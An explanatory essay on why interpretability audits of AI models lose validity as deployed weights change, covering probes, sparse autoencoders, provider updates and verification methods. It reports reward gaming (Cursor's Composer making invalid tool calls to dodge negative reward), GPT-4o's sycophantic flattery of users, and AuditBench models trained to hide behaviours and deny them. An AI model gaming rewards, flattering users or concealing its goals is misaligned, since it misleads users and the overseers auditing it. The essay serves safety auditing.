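# How long an interpretability audit of an AI model stays valid when the model keeps being updated

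## What an interpretability audit reads, and why it describes one set of weights

An interpretability audit is an examination of an AI model's internal workings that results in stated claims about the model. The auditor studies the numbers a model computes while producing an answer and tries to infer what the model represents, what it is about to do and, most ambitiously, what goals it is disposed to pursue. Claims about goals matter most for safety, because a model could pursue something its developers never intended and still answer every test question acceptably. But any such claim describes the model the auditor examined. Developers change the models they serve every few weeks, sometimes more often, so an audit finished in March may describe a model that is no longer in use by May.

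Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to measure how well audits work. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained the models not to admit it. An automated investigator, itself a language model, had ten guesses to identify the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in up to 58.0 percent with the best tools, which send the model large numbers of varied prompts. Tools that read the model's internals helped on some models and hurt on others. At present, then, reading a model's internals does not beat prompting it well, but if internal reading worked well enough, it could reveal states that no prompt happens to bring out.

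### Weights and activations

A language model turns input into output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it does this, and training adjusts them. Most of this training is pretraining, on a huge body of text. Post-training then teaches the model to behave as an assistant, through fine-tuning on examples followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Most updates repeat or extend post-training. A checkpoint is one set of weights saved during or after training, and two checkpoints sold under the same product name still have different weights.

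Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next. Text passes through a stack of layers, and after each layer the model has a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each list contains 4,096 numbers.

Many concepts that people understand correspond to directions in the space of activations. The further an activation lies along one of these directions, the more strongly the concept is present. A direction that somebody has matched to a concept is called a concept direction. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the design of these models forces them to represent concepts this way. The parts of a model pass information to one another largely through weighted sums, and later parts can pick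 up a concept through a weighted sum only if its direction stays the same whatever the surrounding text.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, follows the usual recipe: choose a layer, record the activations for a few hundred prompts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. For an activation x, the score is

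score = w · x + b

where w is a list of fitted coefficients, b is an offset, and the dot means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A score above zero counts as "harmful".

Suppose a model had three activations instead of 4,096, and fitting the probe gave w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1. A harmful prompt that produces x = (2, 1, 3) scores 4 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 2, and a harmless one that produces x = (0.5, 1, 3) scores 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −1. The probe classifies both correctly. The third activation could rise from 3 to 300 without changing either score, because its weight in w is zero. More generally, any change in the activations at right angles to w leaves the score the same.

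Somebody has to decide beforehand what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such decision. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of features from unlabelled activations, in the form that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first formula turns an activation x into a long list f of feature strengths (ReLU replaces negative values with zero). The second rebuilds an approximation x̂ by adding up the directions of the active features. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping the number of active features small. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. One feature responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers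 amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively.

### From concepts to goals

Concept-based goal reading means inferring what a model pursues from its internal concepts, once somebody has translated these into human terms. It involves several claims, and they are not equally secure. Take an auditor who suspects a model of seeking its users' approval. The auditor has to defend all of the following:

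1. This direction in the activations stands for the concept of user approval.
2. The concept is active in certain situations, for example when users show the model their own work.
3. Its activity causes the model to praise the work.
4. The pattern amounts to a goal: the model pursues approval.

Auditors can test whether a direction matches a concept, but they rarely test this fully. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in a sparse autoencoder's training makes its features readable. A person or another model names the features afterwards by inspecting the inputs that activate each one most strongly, and a name can fit those inputs well while describing only something that tends to accompany the real cause. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, just under half of the features seemed interpretable at all when Claude itself interpreted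 them. Probes have the same problem. Those that Tsatsos trained to detect harmful requests also flagged 29 to 42 percent of prompts that only sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a known safeguard, which is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If the second probe also does well, the method may just be memorising words.

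The easiest thing to establish is whether a direction is active in a given situation, since an auditor can run the input and check. Covering enough situations is harder. One of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. None of the tools that read internals helped to find it. Several of them, including the sparse autoencoder, used a fixed set of 50 generic prompts, which probably never triggered the behaviour.

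To show that a feature causes an output, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether the output changes as predicted. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found a "Texas" feature active before the answer "Austin". When they suppressed it and put a California feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of intervention as the best available standard, and add that it took a lot of human effort for each prompt. Skipping it is risky because a feature can be readable and still have almost no effect on the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke its direction down into sparse-autoencoder features. Only about 12 percent of the features that the probe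 weighted most were also among those that most affected the model's answer. Removing these shared features flipped the answer on up to 27 percent of statements, compared with 6 percent for features that only the probe relied on and 1 percent for random ones. This is clear evidence, but it comes from one model and one true-or-false task.

Inferring a goal from such a pattern is the weakest step. A list of active concepts doesn't show what the model does with them. Chalmers observes that if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief, or a supposition for the sake of argument, and it is not obvious that probes or sparse autoencoders can tell these apart. Training a probe for goals would require models whose goals are already known. The only hidden goals anyone knows for certain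 are those that researchers planted themselves, so auditors of a commercial model have no known hidden goals to check their findings against.

Causal evidence does not close this gap. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder turns activations into English sentences, and some of these sentences described a model as believing it was being tested. The measure changed as expected when the researchers steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that tracked only the formatting of test prompts would have changed in the same way.

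Chalmers separates attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. Auditors want to find the standing attitudes, but they have to infer them from activations sampled at particular moments, because that is what their tools read.

The strongest recent evidence that something goal-like can be read from a model comes from programming tasks. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct prompts that listed two to four sub-tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) whose output encoded the next sub-task. Three tokens before the relevant code began, a description generated from that output matched the coming step about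 90 percent of the time. When the researchers transplanted the same output into a program in another language, the model carried out the same step there in 96 percent of cases, so the encoding affects what the model writes and does not depend on particular words.

Whether the sub-task counts as a goal depends on the definition. The model seems to work it out afresh from the prompt again and again, so it qualifies if a goal only has to be explicitly represented whenever the system acts, but not if a goal must be one lasting internal state. The more pressing limit for an auditor is that these sub-goals were written in the prompt in plain English and lasted for a few lines of code. Outside programming, the same method identified the rule behind simple word puzzles only 36 percent of the time on average, and for ordinary conversation Sen Sharma and colleagues give examples but no score. More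 generally, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems.

### Why the reading belongs to one checkpoint

Every step in this chain depends on activations from one checkpoint. In the example above, w = (2, −1, 0) was fitted to activations from the old weights. Suppose the developer retrains the model and the first two activations swap roles. The harmful prompt now produces (1, 2, 3), which the old probe scores as 2 − 2 + 0 − 1 = −1, or "harmless". The harmless prompt produces (1, 0.5, 3), which scores 2 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5, or "harmful". Both readings are wrong, even though the new model separates the two prompts exactly as well as the old one did. A new probe with w = (−1, 2, 0) and the same offset would again give 2 and −1.

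The theory of concept directions supports the same conclusion. In the definition that Saurez and colleagues use, a concept's direction depends only on the concept and the model's parameters. A direction can therefore hold across contexts, but nothing guarantees that it will hold once the parameters change. Real updates usually change a model less than a swap does, and Tsatsos found that old probes often keep working, but an auditor can't know whether they still work without checking.

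All this applies to weight changes, which are updates that make the service run on different weights. A serving change keeps the trained weights but changes something around them, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the filters or the numerical precision. It can still change the model's behavior and so make an auditor's claims about that behavior false, but it gives much less reason to expect that concept directions have moved.

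### Three ways an update can break an audit

Sparse autoencoders can also stop working when the model changes, as the reading did after the swap. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) retrained two small models five times, each time on text that the previous version had written, and kept applying the sparse autoencoder dictionary they had learned from the original. Compared with models retrained on human text, its reconstructions generally got worse from round to round, by an amount that depended on the layer. Adjusting the dictionary to each new version largely repaired the reconstruction, but in the smaller model, information that had been concentrated in a few features was now spread over many. An auditor who checked only reconstruction quality would have missed this and concluded that the old labels were safe to use. Training a model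 on its own output is harsher than a normal product update, so the effect of a normal update may differ in size. Gupte and colleagues note that most work on these dictionaries examines a model that does not change.

In other cases the measurement still works, but the property it measures has changed. Suppose the direction for user approval is the same as before, but the concept is now active in half of all conversations instead of a few. The direction can still be used to measure the concept, but the old finding about how often it is active is now false. A single post-training update can cause this kind of change, as when OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o made the model markedly more flattering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes directions for character traits that researchers obtain by subtracting one group's average activation from another's,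 and notes that fine-tuning can shift such traits. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses this for monitoring, running the same 115 neutral prompts through every checkpoint of a fine-tuning run and tracking how far the trait readings drift. The aim is to predict emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

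These two failures are easy to confuse. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) correctly reasons that if the dictionary stays frozen, any change in its output must come from the model, but the output alone doesn't show what changed in the model. If a feature stops activating after an update, the model may be using the concept less, or the concept may have moved to a direction the old dictionary does not cover. Telling these apart requires new labelled examples from the new checkpoint.

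Finally, the model may have acquired something for which the audit had no label. In the three-number example, suppose retraining teaches the model a new distinction and stores it in the third activation. The old probe gives that activation a weight of zero, so its scores stay the same and the report shows no problem. Probes can only find properties that someone chose in advance, a limit that *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists among the standard caveats. A frozen sparse autoencoder does slightly better because it may reconstruct the activations less accurately when they contain new structure, but it has no feature that identifies what was added. There is reason to expect post-training in particular to add such structure, since Tsatsos cites work in which some post-training methods gave models a distinct internal mechanism for refusing requests. This is the worst of the three failures for an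 audit of goals, because the old labels would miss a goal that an update had introduced.

An audit's period of validity is the time during which its claims remain true of the model that users reach. Its length depends on what each update did to the model, so it cannot be determined from the report's date alone. The practical questions are whether auditors can repeat the audit as fast as developers release models, and which events should require them to repeat part or all of it. A re-audit trigger is an event or measurement that requires such a repeat under a rule set in advance.

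## How deployed models change, and what users are told

To judge whether an old finding still holds, an auditor first needs to know what the developer has changed since. Developers publish some of this information, but how much depends on the company, the product, and whether the user calls the model by a fixed name or opens an app. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

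### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the following year, the company released five major updates aimed at personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each update involved new post-training and therefore changed the model's weights. Engineers often tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model, and evaluated that model before launch.

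OpenAI began releasing the April update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

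Within a week, OpenAI served users the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and the old weights again. An audit of the earlier version would have applied to the served model on Wednesday 23 April, but not on Saturday, and would have applied again the following Wednesday. During the rollout and the rollback, OpenAI was presumably serving both versions at once. Before the rollout, it had also given the candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. An audit can therefore stop being valid and later become valid again, and at any given moment it can hold for some users and not for others.

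In reinforcement learning, the developer scores each response with several reward signals, and their relative weighting shapes how the finished model behaves. OpenAI's April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not determine how much each change contributed, and its evidence about memory came only from some individual cases. But if the assessment is right, even a complete list of the changes, with a good test result for each, would not have revealed the problem to an auditor.

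The tests on the combined model did not catch the problem either. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. No test in the deployment process measured it, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. The company released the update based on the evaluations and the A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision. It also reserved red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for frontier models and risky new products, and public reports on safety testing for big launches.

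OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It did publish release notes, but later judged that they gave too little information about what had changed. A user who read them could not have predicted what the update would do. OpenAI's account concerns only ChatGPT. Developers who build software on OpenAI's models reach them through an API (a programming interface), where they can request a model by a dated identifier. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the weights behind any dated identifier changed.

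OpenAI made two promises to communicate better, one stronger than the other. In its list of improvements, it said it would tell users about updates to ChatGPT's models, whether "subtle" or not, and explain known limitations. In the lessons at the end, it said only that it would try to communicate subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. Under the weaker promise, OpenAI decides in advance which changes are meaningful, a judgement it got wrong in April.

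### New weights behind an old name

API users have more protection than app users because they name the model they want, but the provider can still send their requests to a different one. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated gemini-3.7-flash and began routing every request for it to gemini-3.8-flash. It also deprecated gemini-3.5-flash and routed those requests to gemini-3.6-flash. Google had released 3.7 Flash eight weeks earlier, on 13 August, with an introductory price that was to last until the end of December. Google's developer changelog contains no warning before the day of the switch.

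A shutdown would have been less of a problem for auditors than a redirect, because requests to a missing model fail and somebody notices. After a redirect, the software keeps working with the same model identifier that appears in the old audit report. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of how long fairness audits of commercial models remain true, found that Google disclosed this substitution in the changelog but not in the model's responses, where an auditor would need it.

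A redirect can change settings as well as weights. With 3.6 Flash, Google deprecated the parameters that control how randomly a model picks its words, such as temperature. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* go further, stating that the new model ignores custom values for them. A developer who had fixed the temperature for 3.5 Flash, perhaps to keep its answers repeatable, may now get different weights and randomness under the old name.

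Anyone who uses an alias such as gemini-flash-latest has accepted that the model will change. Google pointed that alias to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. But users cannot tell from a name's form whether it is an alias or a fixed identifier. Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash, although its version number makes it look fixed. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias because it has no date, but Anthropic ties it permanently to one checkpoint. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls the belief that such names are aliases a common misconception. The mistake is understandable because Anthropic's short names for models before the 4.6 generation are aliases. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 leads to the most recent dated version.

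### A model that its users retrain

Cursor, which makes a code editor, changes the weights of Composer, its model for writing and editing programs, far more often than this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on the people who use it. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns the users' responses into reward signals, and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to catch significant regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release up to four or five new checkpoints a day behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.

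The updates come this quickly because this kind of training works best on data from the version of the model about to be adjusted, and each update makes the existing data out of date.

The average changes are modest. In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. But averages can hide changes in a model's dispositions, and Jackson and colleagues report two of these. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls never earned a negative reward. At another point, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its rate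 of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention, but Cursor's staff noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues call the broken tool calls deliberate, but their evidence is behavioural and fits a learned habit as well as a goal. Cursor noticed the other behaviour, the clarifying questions, by watching what the model did. Jackson and colleagues mention no examination of the model's internals.

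A simpler example makes it easier to see how a reward fixes a disposition. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, sets out a stripped-down version of the reward for Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model. A suggestion that the user accepts earns 0.75, a suggestion that the user rejects earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

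0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25. A model trained to maximise the reward will therefore show only suggestions that have more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. If the engineers had chosen 0.5 and −0.5 instead, the same procedure would have produced a threshold of 50 percent. Engineers can edit these two numbers in a minute, and users would not see the edit.

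Jain presumes that the model represents the chance of acceptance in its activations. If so, a probe for that chance could still work after the threshold changed, even though the auditor's conclusion about what makes the model act would be out of date. The real reward is more complicated, but the Tab model that Cursor introduced in September 2025 did behave quite differently from its predecessor, making 21 percent fewer suggestions with an acceptance rate 28 percent higher.

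Composer was also built on another company's model. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights, further on code, and then adjusted all of its weights through reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. The engineers also added rewards during the process when they saw unwanted habits, such as leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments. The findings of an audit of Kimi K2.5 therefore need to be rechecked before they are applied to Composer 2.

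### Changes around fixed weights

OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to the system prompt was a serving change. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model identifier will never change, but the promise doesn't cover the infrastructure around them: the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests), and the logic that picks each word from the model's predictions. It says the resulting differences in behaviour are occasional and minor, and tells users who notice one to suspect the infrastructure first.

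The return of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 was a larger serving change. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. Three days later, after Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everybody. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model came back on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Facchini classes the case as a serving change with unchanged weights. Anthropic's announcement describes only the new classifier, but Facchini's reading fits the company's general rule. Anthropic communicated this change much better than OpenAI communicated its own in April 2025, because it told users about the change and its main drawback before they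 could encounter them.

A change in how a model is served can reduce how much of the service an audit covers, even if the model's weights stay the same. An audit's claims about Fable 5's weights still hold after the classifier change, but some answers come from another model. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Claude Opus 4.8 has its own concept directions, which an audit of Fable 5 does not cover. Anthropic said at the June launch that its safeguards intervened in under 5 percent of sessions on average, and the new classifier intervenes more readily.

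Two products can also share the same weights. Anthropic sells one underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of security specialists as Mythos 5. An audit of what the model represents applies to both products, but auditors need to specify the product when they report what users can get the model to do, because their safeguards differ.

### How long one set of weights stays in service

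Release dates give a rough idea of how often models change. GPT-4o had five updates in roughly fifty weeks, or about one every ten weeks. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September, at intervals of 63, 23 and 20 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, on 1 September. Google Cloud's notes list Claude Opus 5 under 24 July. When Jain described the industry in September 2025, a named release every few months was typical. A year later, Google's Flash models were arriving about every three weeks.

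A new release does not by itself end the validity of an old audit, because users may be able to stay with the old model. Google went on serving 3.7 Flash for five weeks after 3.8 Flash had come out. What matters is when the weights change for somebody who does nothing, and that depends mostly on what this person calls:

| What the user calls | Example | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| A product in an app | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2024–25 | About every ten weeks |
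| An automatic setting | Composer behind Cursor's Auto | As often as every five hours |
| An alias | gemini-flash-latest | 21 January and 19 May 2026, among other dates |
| A version number that the provider later redirects | gemini-3.7-flash | After eight weeks |
| An identifier with a promise of fixed weights | claude-sonnet-4-6 | Not before Anthropic retires it |

An interpretability audit keeps its footing best in the last case, and even there the provider chooses the end date.

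### Notice periods and contracts

Providers publish rules on how much notice they will give before retiring a model. Facchini collected these rules in October 2026 from the public documents of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic and Together AI, which hosts models made by others, and compared them with what had happened to particular models.

| Provider | Promised notice for a standard model | Notice given in practice |
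|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Fable 5.1 still in service; no retirement before September 2027 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | Only a removal date on record for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice in two cases, OpenAI's and Mistral's, and both companies gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for reasons of safety or compliance, but the company gave no reason. The Mistral case is a little weaker because Facchini read the company's policy in October, and it may have been different when Mistral announced the retirement in February 2026.

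Google's changelog may contain a third case. On 26 February 2026, Google announced that it would shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview on 9 March, eleven days later, whereas Facchini found that the rule for previews is two weeks' notice. The same doubt about dates applies. Google also redirected the old identifier to the Gemini 3.1 Pro preview on the day of the shutdown.

Providers make these promises in documentation, which they can edit at any time. Facchini found no clause in the contracts guaranteeing a stable model, and every contract reserves the provider's right to change or discontinue the service. Google may discontinue any API at any time without liability. OpenAI's customers may terminate if OpenAI materially reduces what the service can do, but this right does not keep the old model running. Mistral's contract comes closest to a binding notice period. It requires "reasonable prior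 notice" before a discontinuation but sets no number of days. Anthropic's 60 days do not appear in its commercial terms.

Anthropic also says that it will preserve the weights of its retired models for as long as the company exists. This may matter more to auditors than the notice period because, if Anthropic does so, somebody with access could still compare the old checkpoint with a newer one.

One person sorted all 43 passages in Facchini's survey in a single round, with help from a language model, and nobody repeated the work independently. The survey covers only public documents, and large customers may have negotiated better terms. Its findings on the points that matter most here, the redirect of 3.7 Flash and the exceptions to Anthropic's promise of fixed weights, match the two companies' own publications.

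Notice periods also leave out most of what happens to a model in service, because they apply only to retirements, which have dates. Providers usually give neither notice nor a date for serving changes. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but Facchini found no record of when it made these changes.

This makes later unannounced changes hard to establish. Facchini's evidence on OpenAI covers only models that developers call by identifier, so it does not show whether the company has kept its promise to announce subtle updates to ChatGPT. In one suspicious case, the dated model gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 gave a measurably different pattern of answers after a year under the same identifier. No provider document explains the difference, and Facchini could not tell from the answers whether OpenAI had changed how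 it served the model or replaced the weights.

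## Checking whether the deployed model is still the audited one

The first task after an audit is to keep checking whether users still reach the model the auditor examined. The developer can prove which weights are running. If it doesn't, the auditor can only send prompts to the service and look for changes in the answers. Both approaches require a precise record of what the audit covered.

### What to record

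The most important entry is a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that a standard program computes from the weight file. Changing even one weight produces a different string, so matching hashes mean identical weights. But hashes don't show how much has changed, because two checkpoints one training step apart have hashes as different as those of two unrelated models. If the auditor worked on a pre-release checkpoint, its hash may never match that of any model users can access.

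The hash also leaves out the rest of the service. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, define an advertised model as a bundle of model family, checkpoint, numerical precision, serving settings and interface, which includes the format of tool calls. An audit's claims depend on such items to different degrees:

| What to record | Claims that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | All claims about concept directions, features and internal mechanisms |
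| Numerical precision | Probe scores close to a threshold; exact rates of behaviour |
| System prompt | How often a concept is active; how the model behaves by default |
| Filters and routing | What users can obtain; what share of answers the audited weights produce |
| Tools | What the model does when it can act, for example by running commands |
| Date, identifier and the model name that comes back with each answer | Which service the findings describe, and when |
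| The auditor's own prompts and settings | Every later comparison with the audit |

Providers sometimes quantize a model, which means rounding its weights so that each takes fewer bits to store, to save memory and money. This changes the file's hash even though nobody has retrained the model, so the auditor should record a hash for every version the developer serves.

The model name returned with an answer is worth storing, but Wu and colleagues treat it as evidence, not proof. A provider that has substituted another model can still return the name the user requested.

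### Proof from the developer

If a developer publishes the hash of the weights it is serving, the auditor still has to trust that the hash came from those weights. Attested hardware removes much of this need for trust. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects the software running inside it from outside access and tampering. The chip measures this software and signs a report about it.

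*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how this can work for secret weights. The developer runs an open-source server program inside the protected area, and the chip's report identifies the program's code, which anyone can inspect. The program computes the hash of the weights it has loaded and adds it to the signed report. An auditor who trusts the chip can therefore trust that this code ran and that the hash is correct, without seeing the weights. A separate certificate links the hash to scores on a safety benchmark. The certificate's format is open, so it could presumably carry the findings of an interpretability audit instead.

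The protection appears to slow the model only modestly, based on the one direct measurement. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, served Llama-3-8B from a single Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. The protection delayed the first token by 9 to 16 percent. It cut throughput by 15 percent when the server handled one request at a time, but by only 3 percent when the server handled 64 at once, which is closer to how providers work.

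Frontier models, however, don't fit on one chip. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest recommended installation of Kimi K2, with its full context length, takes 16 GPUs, and Cai and colleagues did not test any model spread over several. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes an earlier prototype that had to run a quantized model on ordinary processors, estimates that a production version on suitable GPUs would have an overhead of about five times. The measured 3 percent deserves more weight than that estimate, but it may not hold for a model a hundred times larger.

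Attestation also requires the auditor to trust the chip's manufacturer. A report about one server gives no information about other servers the developer's router may send requests to, so the check has to cover the connection a user actually gets. Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main obstacle, since providers have to install the hardware and be willing to offer the reports.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash, and then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to an answer. The proof shows that the committed weights produced this answer and reveals nothing else about them. This is the strongest guarantee available, but generating the proofs is far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one system took about 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Another system,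 zkLLM, took 986 seconds for the commitments and 803 seconds for the proof for each pass through the 13-billion-parameter version, and each pass yields one token. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days for the commitments and 19 days for the proofs.

The 23-day figure may be too pessimistic. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving that a developer trained a model as claimed, the developer commits to the released weights once and reuses that commitment in later audits. Those audits would still require proving time. The benchmarks in *zkLLMPoT* stop at 13 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, has about a trillion.

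Faster methods save time by checking only part of a computation or only some requests. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and lets the client verify a proof in about 12 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove an inference of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The protocol's proofs are larger, at 3.4 megabytes against zkLLM's 183 kilobytes. It saves time by revealing only the activations along a path through the network, so a single proof covers only part of the computation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses spot checks instead. The auditor sends requests as an ordinary user would, then reveals its identity and demands proof after receiving the answers. By then the server has already committed to its intermediate results, so it can't treat these requests differently. *Trusting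 What You Cannot See* (2026) combines both approaches by replaying blocks of the provider's computation inside attested hardware, and warns that the commitments and the checking both add heavy overhead for large language models.

Attested hardware therefore looks like the better prospect for the next few years. Where a developer offers it, the auditor can find out whether the deployed weights are the ones covered by the report.

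### Log-probability tracking

An auditor without such proof has to rely on what the service returns. Before outputting each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities (log-probabilities) along with the text. These contain much more information about the model than the one token it outputs.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turn this into a test that needs a single token of output:

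1. The auditor sends the prompt "x" and requests one token, plus the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates (5 to 20, depending on the provider).
2. The auditor repeats the request, for example ten times. The values fluctuate even when the model is the same, because providers process requests in varying batches and on different chips.
3. At a later date, the auditor collects a second set in the same way. If a token is missing from one response's list, it gets the lowest value on that list.
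4. The auditor averages each token's log-probability within each set and calculates how far apart the two sets are.
5. The auditor mixes all the responses, splits them at random into two new sets, and repeats the calculation. After many random splits, the share that gives a distance at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

With n tokens, whose averages are a₁ to aₙ in the first set and b₁ to bₙ in the second, the distance is

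S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose only two tokens ever appear. Their averages are −0.50 and −1.20 in March, and −0.60 and −1.00 in April. Then S = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.15 or more, p = 0.003, and the auditor can conclude that something about the service has changed.

To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 slightly altered versions of each of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The test detected a single step of fine-tuning on a single conversation, which is about the smallest training update possible. Across all the alterations, its AUC was 0.915, meaning it scored a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year. An older test that compares longer answers would cost $146 a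 year, and its AUC was only 0.67.

The test is weaker on updates made with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. In the smallest of the five models, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step did.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints (each one provider's access point for one model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect stability. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. They could not confirm most of these findings. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two did not reply. On live services, they flagged only jumps at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level, so a single training step that is detectable in the laboratory could easily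 go unnoticed there.

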